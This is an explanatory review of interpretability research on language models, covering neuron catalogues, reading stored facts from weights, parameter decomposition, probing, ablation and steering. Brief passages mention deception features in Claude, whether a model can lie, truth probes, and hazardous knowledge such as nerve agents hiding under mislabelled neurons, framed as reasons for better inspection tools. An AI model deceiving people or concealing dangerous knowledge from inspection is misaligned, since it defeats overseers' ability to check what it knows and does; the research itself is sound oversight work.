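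In InceptionV1, an early image classifier, one neuron responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a small one-layer transformer, and rated the transformer's neurons for comparison. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

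*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives two further reasons why the field moved away from individual neurons. Representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, so a label that was right at layer 10 might be wrong at layer 20. Recalling a single fact also seemed to involve many neurons.

Some researchers kept working on neurons anyway. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They used this to trace circuits, the sets of components that together produce a particular behaviour, without training a second network. A larger claim, that most neurons can be understood one at a time, came in October.

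### Related jobs or arbitrary ones

Cammarata, whose essay attributed the disorder in InceptionV1's last layer to its architecture, makes a similar case for language models. He argues that most neurons with apparently unrelated jobs acquired them through ordinary growth during training, which he calls recursive generalization. A neuron's first job leads to related ones, and those lead to others. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic. If superposition were the explanation, learning one of a neuron's jobs would reveal almost nothing about the others, since the network would have grouped them only because they rarely interfere.

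Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3. The 90% figure is far higher than the 1.7%, but the two come from different measures, tools and models, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves.

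Some of the improvement comes from better tools. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the Titanic, and an automatic tool had assigned it several unrelated functions. In many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata says the 90% figure also depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. The Titanic neuron, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The figure changes too with what counts as a single thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count together. When he looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He kept the 90% estimate in because early readers wanted a number, but he warns against relying on it too heavily.

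Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, picks out two other pieces of evidence from the essay. When Cammarata restricted layers to very few neurons, the neurons seemed to stay interpretable instead of coming to represent unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders also mostly found copies of existing neurons. If that holds generally, building a dictionary of an MLP block would take a lot of work to produce a list the model already contains.

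However, deciding whether two jobs are related is partly a matter of judgement. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, Cammarata now thinks that the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape common to both. That may be correct, but with enough imagination people can connect almost any two things. A fair control would be to mix texts from two different neurons and see how often the same raters found a connection. Chris Potts of Stanford University told reporters that the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure and the 90% could both be right, since researchers could know the main job of every neuron without knowing how a million of them combine to produce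 an answer.

The "iy" neuron has better support than the V shape, because its training history shows the intermediate steps. But that history doesn't solve the naming problem, since a reader who looked up an entry called "the letters iy" would have no reason to expect "do it yourself".

### Predicting a neuron from its description

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) is the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It covers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP block consists of many small blocks called experts. A router sends each token to only a few of these experts, and one additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

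For each token and layer, the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2.0, the correct next token would typically have received about 6% less probability. So the model's predictions depend mainly on a small number of strong activations. Different neurons are strong on different tokens, though, so this doesn't shorten the catalogue. The loss is also an average, like the scores used for dictionaries, so it could hide serious damage to some rare piece of knowledge.

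Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This approach relies less on whether a person can see a link between two texts, although any grouping method needs a rule for how different two activations must be to count as separate. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

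The researchers also had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. As with feature labels, a comparison with random text does little to show whether a description is too broad. For example, "places in the American West" would score well for a neuron specific to Colorado unless the test included passages about Utah.

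The second test is more demanding because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron responds at each token, which is hard to do from a vague description. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse, which increases its loss. The researchers replaced the missing activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, and this reversed about 73% of the recoverable increase in loss. If the recoverable increase were 0.10, for example, the predicted values would reverse about 0.073 of it. But the test covers only the range in which the neuron is highly active, so it provides little evidence about weaker activations.

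Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new passages, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something the neurons respond to, but not that they identify everything. A passage about Colorado could activate a neuron that strongly even if the description missed the neuron's response to tornadoes.

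### How many neurons a token needs

All the sparsity figures in that paper come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models by finding how many neurons each had to keep per token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, single-expert models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times.

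The Goodfire result also looks less extreme when the shared expert is counted. Tigges and colleagues left that expert untouched, so the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons in total. Ranking all the active neurons together, including the shared expert's, lowers the share the model needs to 12%.

The neurons can still be named, but the catalogue is harder to use, since someone who wanted to know what the largest Gemma model was doing at one token would have up to 286,000 entries to read. Someone investigating a particular answer would have fewer, because a circuit needs only the neurons that affect that answer. Arora and colleagues studied such circuits, so their finding that neurons are sparse doesn't conflict with the larger counts.

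inneratom-ai's other objection concerns mixture-of-experts models in particular. Neurons in an expert look unusually selective, but they only ever receive the tokens that the router has sent them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent tidiness in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The same may not be true of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check there. A labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% is also still to come.

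### What a neuron adds to the stream

Most earlier descriptions of neurons relied on the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector w, so they could read w with the Jacobian lens, which shows the words a vector makes the model more likely to produce. They could then check the result by switching the neuron off.

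One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is hard to interpret from its inputs, and its automatic description doesn't help, but in both cases it adds "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. A neuron can respond to any number of unrelated situations and still pass, as long as it adds one coherent thing to the stream. The lens can also only show things that have a one-token name, so it could miss a second contribution, such as a signal about sentence structure. The entry "adds John" is accurate but not very informative about what the model knows. The model presumably knows about the Gospel and the password cracker, but the name "John" doesn't identify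 either. A useful entry would have to record the situations the neuron responds to as well as what it adds.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers the old worry about representations changing between layers. It would also make a catalogue easier to organise, because one could group all the neurons that add "John", whatever layer they are in. Separate dictionaries for each layer have no common scale, so someone has to work out which of their features correspond.

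The names seem good enough for some practical purposes. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

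### Weak activations and unusual texts

Neurons are most useful as catalogue entries when their activations are strong. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and the descriptions are also most precise there. The large majority of activations are the weaker ones in between, and there is some reason to be suspicious of them. Researchers who redesigned a model's neurons in 2022 to make them easier to interpret later came to believe that overlapping concepts might be hidden in the model's smaller activations. If the same is true of current models, a catalogue based on strong activations would look clean because it left out those overlapping concepts.

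The choice of text also affects the results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the neuron results need testing on material unlike ordinary documents, such as gibberish, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. These are the situations in which developers most need to know what a model is doing. The essay also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt would. Shone and Dunlap support the concern about datasets by citing earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

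A dictionary has no feature for a rare concept that was missing from its training data. In a catalogue of neurons, the same concept may account for only a few of the activations of a neuron named after something else. Missing the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes is harmless, but knowledge of a nerve agent could be filed the same way under pesticides, and a reader who searched the catalogue for nerve agents would not find it.

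## Reading stored facts from the weights

Feature labels and most neuron descriptions come from watching a model process text, so they miss any knowledge the model doesn't use on that text. But if a model has learned how to make a nerve agent, that knowledge is in its weights even while it is translating a menu. Researchers who could read the weights directly would not have to guess which texts would make the model use it.

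### MLP blocks as key-value memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an account of how MLP blocks store what a model has learned. Each neuron has a key k, the weights that determine which inputs it responds to, and a value v, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Leaving out some constants, the block computes

MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ)vₙ,

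where x is the incoming vector and f is the nonlinear function, here ReLU. The block compares x with every key and adds up the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best. If a key matched "the capital of France" and its value promoted "Paris", that neuron would store the fact. In newer gated networks, two vectors share the job of the key.

Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that matched each key best and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key in the sixth layer matched military passages ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer matched passages about television programmes. The threshold for a pattern was lenient, at three passages out of 25, but the patterns together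 covered 65% to 80% of the passages.

The comparison with a lookup table is only partly accurate. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the whole block's top word was not the top word for any single value. A fact can therefore depend on a mixture of values without being stored in any one of them. Even so, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reached the conclusion in its title, so these key-value pairs may be about as good a starting point for a catalogue as a trained dictionary.

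### Projecting a weight vector onto the vocabulary

A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so we can treat it as if it were the model's final vector and score every word against it:

word scores = U · v,

where U is the matrix that the model uses to score the next token. This is the logit lens applied to a weight vector instead of an activation.

Suppose a tiny model has two dimensions and three words, whose rows in U are (1, 2) for "Paris", (1, −1) for "Rome" and (−2, 0) for "boat". One neuron has the value (0.5, 1). Its scores are 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 for "Paris", −0.5 for "Rome" and −1 for "boat". These convert to probabilities of about 93%, 5% and 3%, so we would label the neuron "promotes Paris". If its key is (1, 2) and the incoming vector is (1, 0.5), the match is 1 + 1 = 2 and the neuron adds twice its value. This doubles all three scores without changing their order,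 so we can rank the words without running the model.

In the Wikipedia model, the top word for one value in the last layer is "line". Of the 50 training passages that best match its key, 42 continue with that word, including one that ends "with one ship of the". For most values, the match is much weaker. Geva and colleagues compared each value's top word with the word that followed its key's best-matching passage. The two almost never agreed in the first ten layers, and agreement reached only about 3.5% in the later ones. Chance agreement would be 0.0004%, so the values clearly contain information about the next word, but their top words alone are not enough to build a catalogue. The early layers may also represent words differently from the last one. The Jacobian lens corrects for such differences, but computing it requires running the model on text.

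Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to keys and attention weights, so that no step needs any text. A key k acts on an activation x through the product x · k. Because x can be converted into a list of word scores and back without loss, this product can be rewritten as a comparison between a list of word scores for x and one for k. The key's list shows which words it responds to. An exact conversion back requires an inverse of the embedding matrix, but the top few words this inverse produced represented the vector poorly. Since people would read only the top words in a list of 50,000, Dar and colleagues used a simpler approximation whose top words represented the vector better.

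They also trained GPT-2 further on film reviews and projected only the changes in its weights. The resulting words described people's opinions of films. This may be more practical than reading a whole network, because developers often want to know what the latest round of training added.

### Relations in attention heads

A catalogue of MLP weights would still leave out the attention part of each layer, which consists of several heads. Each head copies information from some positions to others and transforms it on the way. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, worked out these transformations without running the model. For each head they computed

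M = E · W · U,

where E contains the input vector for every token, W is the head's transformation and U again scores the output. Each entry of M measures how strongly the head promotes one token when it reads another. A vocabulary of 130,000 tokens gives 17 billion entries per head.

To find heads that link countries to capitals, Elhelo and Geva took a list of pairs such as France and Paris and counted how often the capital was among the head's top tokens for the country, usually the top 10 or 25. A head qualified if this happened for at least 15% of the pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, these scores correlated at 0.85 with what the heads did when the model read a prompt naming the country. For companies and their products, the correlation was only 0.46.

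They then switched off the highest-scoring heads for each relation. The table gives the accuracy of one of the six models they studied:

| Relation | All heads on | Its own heads off | Random heads off | Control tasks, all heads on | Control tasks, its own heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% | 90% |
| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% | 89% |
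| Object to category | 78% | 39% | 68% | 90% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 63% |

Analysis of the weights had identified heads that are necessary for capitals but not for the control tasks. The heads for comparatives are clearly also used for other tasks.

This test needs a list of relations, but Elhelo and Geva also tried a version that doesn't. For each head, they selected the tokens whose vectors it amplifies most, collected the tokens it maps them to, and had GPT-4o describe the pattern. In GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, this produced descriptions for 62% of the heads. One described a previously unreported operation that turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". Of the methods here, this version comes closest to producing a catalogue without input text or a list of what to look for, although it covers only links between single tokens.

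M also shows what a head does with a token it attends to, but not when the head attends to that token. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) addresses this for some heads in GPT-2 Small whose attention depends little on content. It combines their weights with measurements from a single calibration text to approximate how the surrounding words influence later neurons. One neuron it found distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

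### Splitting the weights into components

Neurons and heads are units that the model's designers chose, and a mechanism the model has learned may not fit neatly into one of them. Parameter decomposition, which researchers have developed since 2025, tries to learn better units. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

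W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each component measures how far the incoming vector x points along v and outputs u scaled by that amount, (v · x)u. The matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows superposition.

A second network estimates how necessary each component is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training lowers these estimates while requiring that the model's output barely change when any combination of the unnecessary components is removed, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score for "Paris" and another subtracts 3. Removing both together leaves the score unchanged, so under a weaker test both might count as unnecessary. The stricter test also removes each one alone, which changes the score by 3, so both count as necessary.

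Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 components they allowed were used, and an average token needed 205. Components in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, so a catalogue organised by head would probably split up some mechanisms. The researchers also used their understanding of the components to manually edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions.

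The decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary components switched on, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12% of its training. The decomposition held up under about 20 steps of a search for the most damaging combination of components, but 160 steps wrecked the output.

Qwen3-8B appears to be the largest model anyone has applied the approach to. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes one of its roughly 250 weight matrices, in the attention part of layer 17, into 36,864 components, about 32 of which are active per token. The method learns a dictionary of features at the same time and pairs each feature with one component, which is active only when the feature is. In a test on a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, a language model tried to pick out which of five passages did not belong with the others.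 It succeeded 62% of the time for these components and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for components found by Bushnaq and colleagues' method.

Both methods need text because the weights alone do not determine how to split a matrix. Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens. For example, a matrix that leaves every two-dimensional vector unchanged can be split into one component along each axis, or into two components along any other pair of perpendicular directions. The methods use the training text to choose between such splits. Knowledge that the model never uses on that text has no influence on the choice, so it would probably end up scattered across components labelled as something else. These methods therefore lose much of the advantage of working with weights.

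### One fact, several paths

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so researchers can still trace the parallel paths through which the model recalls it. For example, the neuron that adds "John" is part of one path for recalling who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who already has a question about the Gospel can piece together the answer from several neurons, but finding all the facts a model knows by looking through its neurons is much harder.

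The "John" neuron also shows how a simple projection can mislead. Its gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it always adds the reverse of its value vector. A list of the words that the value vector itself promotes would omit "John", which would rank at the bottom.

Finding where a model recalls a fact does not necessarily show where to change it. In causal tracing, researchers scramble the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and then restore the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the answer "Seattle", the fact seems to be stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, edited facts at different layers and found that the tracing results barely predicted which edits would succeed. Edits often worked at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. One explanation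 is that an edit can override a fact at any layer it passes through on the way to the output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a catalogue has recorded the right location.

Other ways of locating facts may work better. *Mechanistic Unlearning* distinguishes methods that look for components affecting the output from those that look for the mechanism that retrieves the fact, and reports that edits aimed at the retrieval mechanism were more robust.

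### How many facts the weights could hold

Two experiments give a rough idea of how long a complete list of facts would be. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies and measured how much of the information they could recall. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can only memorise, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

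At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 billion bits. If a fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one answer out of about a million, the model could hold 800 million facts, or 1.44 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter. If each fact took 100 bits, perhaps because the model also had to store an unfamiliar name, the totals would be 160 million and 288 million. These are upper limits, since a real model also needs its weights for grammar and skills, and many facts appear only a few times in its training data.

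A typical dictionary for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features per layer, or about 2.3 million across the model's 36 layers. Even the lowest of these totals would be about 70 facts per feature. The GPT-4 dictionary, with about 15 million live features, would also have far too few for each fact to have its own.

### Concepts without their associations

A dictionary might not need an entry for every fact, because a few concepts can combine into many facts, but a list of concepts doesn't show which combinations the model has learned. For 200 countries and their capitals, a model that has matched them all correctly could have the same 400 entries as one that has them completely scrambled. There are 200! ways to pair them, so specifying the right one takes about 1,245 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 200!), none of which are in the list. The feature for France may often be active with the features for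 both Paris and Lyon, so co-activation doesn't show which city is the capital.

One could try to read the associations from the weights that connect features. If one feature writes along direction d and a later one detects direction e, the product e · d, called a virtual weight, measures the direct connection between them. Two dictionaries of 65,000 features have about 4.2 billion such connections. If the directions were random in 4,096 dimensions, a typical connection would have a size of about 1/64, but about four would be more than six times that strong in the positive direction by chance.

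*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies interference weights, which are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Two features that never interact on real text can still have a large virtual weight between them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. A catalogue of associations taken directly from the weights would therefore include many that the model never uses.

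Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study the problem and scored each connection by how much it affects the model's outputs and whether it helps. This scoring requires running text through the model. Discarding connections between features that are rarely active together would remove many false associations, but it could also remove a real one between a common chemical and its rare use as a weapon.

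## From representing a concept to using it

A model can represent a concept without ever using it on real text, just as its weights can contain a connection that never matters there. An accurate catalogue entry for lying might mean only that the information is decodable, so that someone with access to the activations could tell whether a passage involves a lie. It might also mean that the representation is causal, so that changing this part of the activations would change the output. A further claim is that the model can lie, which would require it to keep up a false story well enough to fool somebody. Each claim needs its own evidence. Even a model that can lie may never do so, as Templeton and colleagues warned in 2024 when they reported deception features in Claude.

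*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusals as an example. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the model normally uses those activations to refuse. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They mostly attribute this to loose vocabulary, such as the word "encodes", and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

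### Information a model keeps without needing it

Networks often keep information that is useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe, which would get 50% by guessing, could still read tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses.

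Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors instead, the two figures fell to about 63% and 64%, but a probe could still decode tense, whether or not the task needed it. In a simpler experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. A probe could detect which strings contained it. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, so a large language model, which has far more capacity, may keep a great deal.

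A language model, however, has a much broader task than these networks. Almost any property of a text helps predict some word, so a property is more likely to be unused for a particular output, or at a particular layer, than unused altogether.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

Amnesic probing, which Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Amnesic Probing*, tests for use by deleting the information. The researchers train a linear probe for a property and scale its weight vector to length 1 to get w. They then replace each activation x with

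x′ = x − (x · w)w.

Now x′ · w is zero for every input, so that probe can no longer detect the property. Another probe may still find it along a different direction, so the researchers repeat the removal with new probes until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they measure how much worse the model performs its normal task.

Removing any directions can hurt performance, so one control removes the same number of random directions. Another gives the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrains its last step. If performance recovers, the property's absence probably caused the drop.

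The table gives results, in per cent, for the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model. BERT's normal accuracy is so high because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Words correct, before | Words correct, property removed | Words correct, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
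| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The start of a phrase is an example of a concept that is decodable but unused. In "the old dog slept", the word "the" starts a phrase and "old" does not. A probe on BERT's last layer gets this right 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, so a catalogue based on probes would include it. But when Elazar and colleagues removed 36 directions to delete the concept, BERT's predictions got very slightly better.

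This shows only that BERT's final step doesn't use phrase starts when the word is visible. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for deleting random directions. Deleting phrase starts from the fifth and seventh layers lowered accuracy most, though still only slightly. BERT apparently uses phrase boundaries in the middle of the network and still carries the information at the end, where it makes little further use of it.

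Positive results from amnesic probing need more care than this negative one. To delete a finer set of 45 parts of speech, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test and found that BERT's accuracy was 14.6% after removing the parts of speech and 4.9% after removing random directions. The procedure destroyed most of BERT's accuracy in both cases. They then tried a gentler method that removes only one direction per label, based on the labels' average activations. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use parts of speech, but the original method exaggerated how much. For the 12 broad types, accuracy fell by 32 points with the original method and 7 with the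 new one.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the phrase tests. But removing too much should make the damage look larger, so this flaw is no reason to doubt a finding of no damage. A better reason is that both methods delete only what a linear probe can find, and a model might use the same property in another form.

### Switching off individual features

With a dictionary, researchers can remove individual features by subtracting their contributions from the activation. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* to examine a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to judge factual statements wrongly. They then ranked 16,384 dictionary features, once by how closely their directions matched the probe's and once by how much a small change in each would affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features on the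 two lists had only 22 in common, though this was more than the two or three expected by chance.

Switching off 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed 27% of the answers. Sets of the same size that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and random sets changed 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5% when the researchers chose features using half the statements and tested them on the other half. A feature can match the probe but have no effect if it is hardly active on these statements. Switching off features that matched the probe and were active changed nearly three times as many answers as switching off features chosen only for matching the probe's direction.

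Even the effective features did not simply control whether the model was honest. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy did not improve. The features clearly affected the output, but the label "truth" would not have been enough to predict how.

If switching off a feature has no effect, another part of the model may be compensating for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found this in factual recall, where removing one attention layer caused another to contribute more. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and a second normally adds 0.5 but adds 3 if the first is missing. Removing the first layer lowers their combined contribution from 3.5 to 3, so the first layer appears to contribute only 0.5. Removing only the second also lowers the total by 0.5. The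 answer's dependence on the two layers becomes clear only when both are removed, which lowers the total by 3.5.

Some of this repair may be automatic. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites work that attributes part of it to the model's rescaling of the residual stream, which enlarges whatever is left after a removal. The paper also describes finding backups by removing the main components and then checking which others matter more than before. This works for a few components, but testing every pair in a dictionary of a million features would take about 500 billion experiments.

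### What steering can establish

Steering tests a feature by strengthening it, and the result depends heavily on which feature is chosen. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov distinguish features that respond to something in the input from features that make particular words more likely in the output. They scored features in Gemma 2 on both roles and found that few scored high on both. Features that respond to the input were more common in the first half of the network, and features that promote output words were more common in the last third.

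For example, one feature in the eighth layer responds to the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on a story, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature, in layer 22, promotes "hair". Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, and stronger steering produced only the word "hair". On a steering benchmark for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features that strongly promote words raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07.

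The same mismatch affects probes. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the direction a classifier learns is worse for steering than the difference between the average activations of the two classes. A failed attempt to steer may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong direction, even though the model uses the concept.

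Successful steering has the opposite problem, because it may create behaviour that the model would not otherwise produce. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. When they set a feature for addition to five times its highest normal value, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. This is good evidence that the feature can make Claude add, but no evidence that Claude confuses multiplication with addition without steering.

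An activation that far outside its normal range can also activate parts of the network that are otherwise inactive. Suppose a feature's strength s never exceeds 2 on real text, and a later neuron computes ReLU(s − 5). The neuron outputs 0 in all normal use. If an experimenter sets s to 10, it outputs 5, and any effect of that output comes from a pathway the model never normally uses. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives artificial examples in which a hidden pathway of this kind produced the answer the experimenter expected, and so seemed to confirm a false hypothesis.

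Gentler interventions can also push activations outside their normal range. If a network's activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, then combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods push activations out of range, including one that only replaces them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. They stress that many of these changes are harmless, since later layers may ignore them. Steering is more convincing evidence when it works at strengths that occur naturally, and when removing the feature has the opposite effect on texts that normally activate it.

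Steering can sometimes be better evidence of capability than of normal behaviour. If strengthening one feature made a model write a correct and detailed synthesis of a poison, the details would have to come from the model, because the feature's direction carries very little information. The model would contain that knowledge even if it never produced the synthesis without steering.

### Having the information and failing to act on it

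Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, compared what a model represents with what it does in medical triage. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Doctors had judged 144 of them hazardous. In its answers, the model flagged 65 of these, or 45%. A linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance.

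The gap was hard to close. One method added a direction based on the cases the model had caught. This corrected 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed, but made it wrong on 4 that it had previously got right. Another method strengthened 20 dictionary features associated with hazards, which changed none of the model's verdicts on the hazardous cases.

The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The two measures are not directly comparable, because the probe's score covers every threshold and the 45% comes from a single one. One doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for research, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages, so a probe that detected only who wrote the text would score about 0.83. The dictionary features' failure is also weak evidence, since the researchers trained the dictionary on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were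 active at once. Still, the experiment shows why a developer shouldn't treat an accurate probe as proof that a model can do the task.

### Predicting what a feature will do

Testing every feature by intervention would be slow, so it would help to predict the effects from the model's connections. In May 2026, Anthropic published a preliminary study of this, *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, by Goel, Kauvar and Turner. In one example, two features that are active when a model gives the colour of grass look almost identical, because both respond to text about green and promote the word "green". But suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other doesn't change it.

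The two features have different effects because they connect to different features. The effective one feeds into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other feeds into features for writing colours as computer codes. The researchers therefore tested the second feature on a question about the code for green, and suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. To rank connections, they weight the direct connection between two features by how often both are active together, which plays down connections between features that are never active together in real text.

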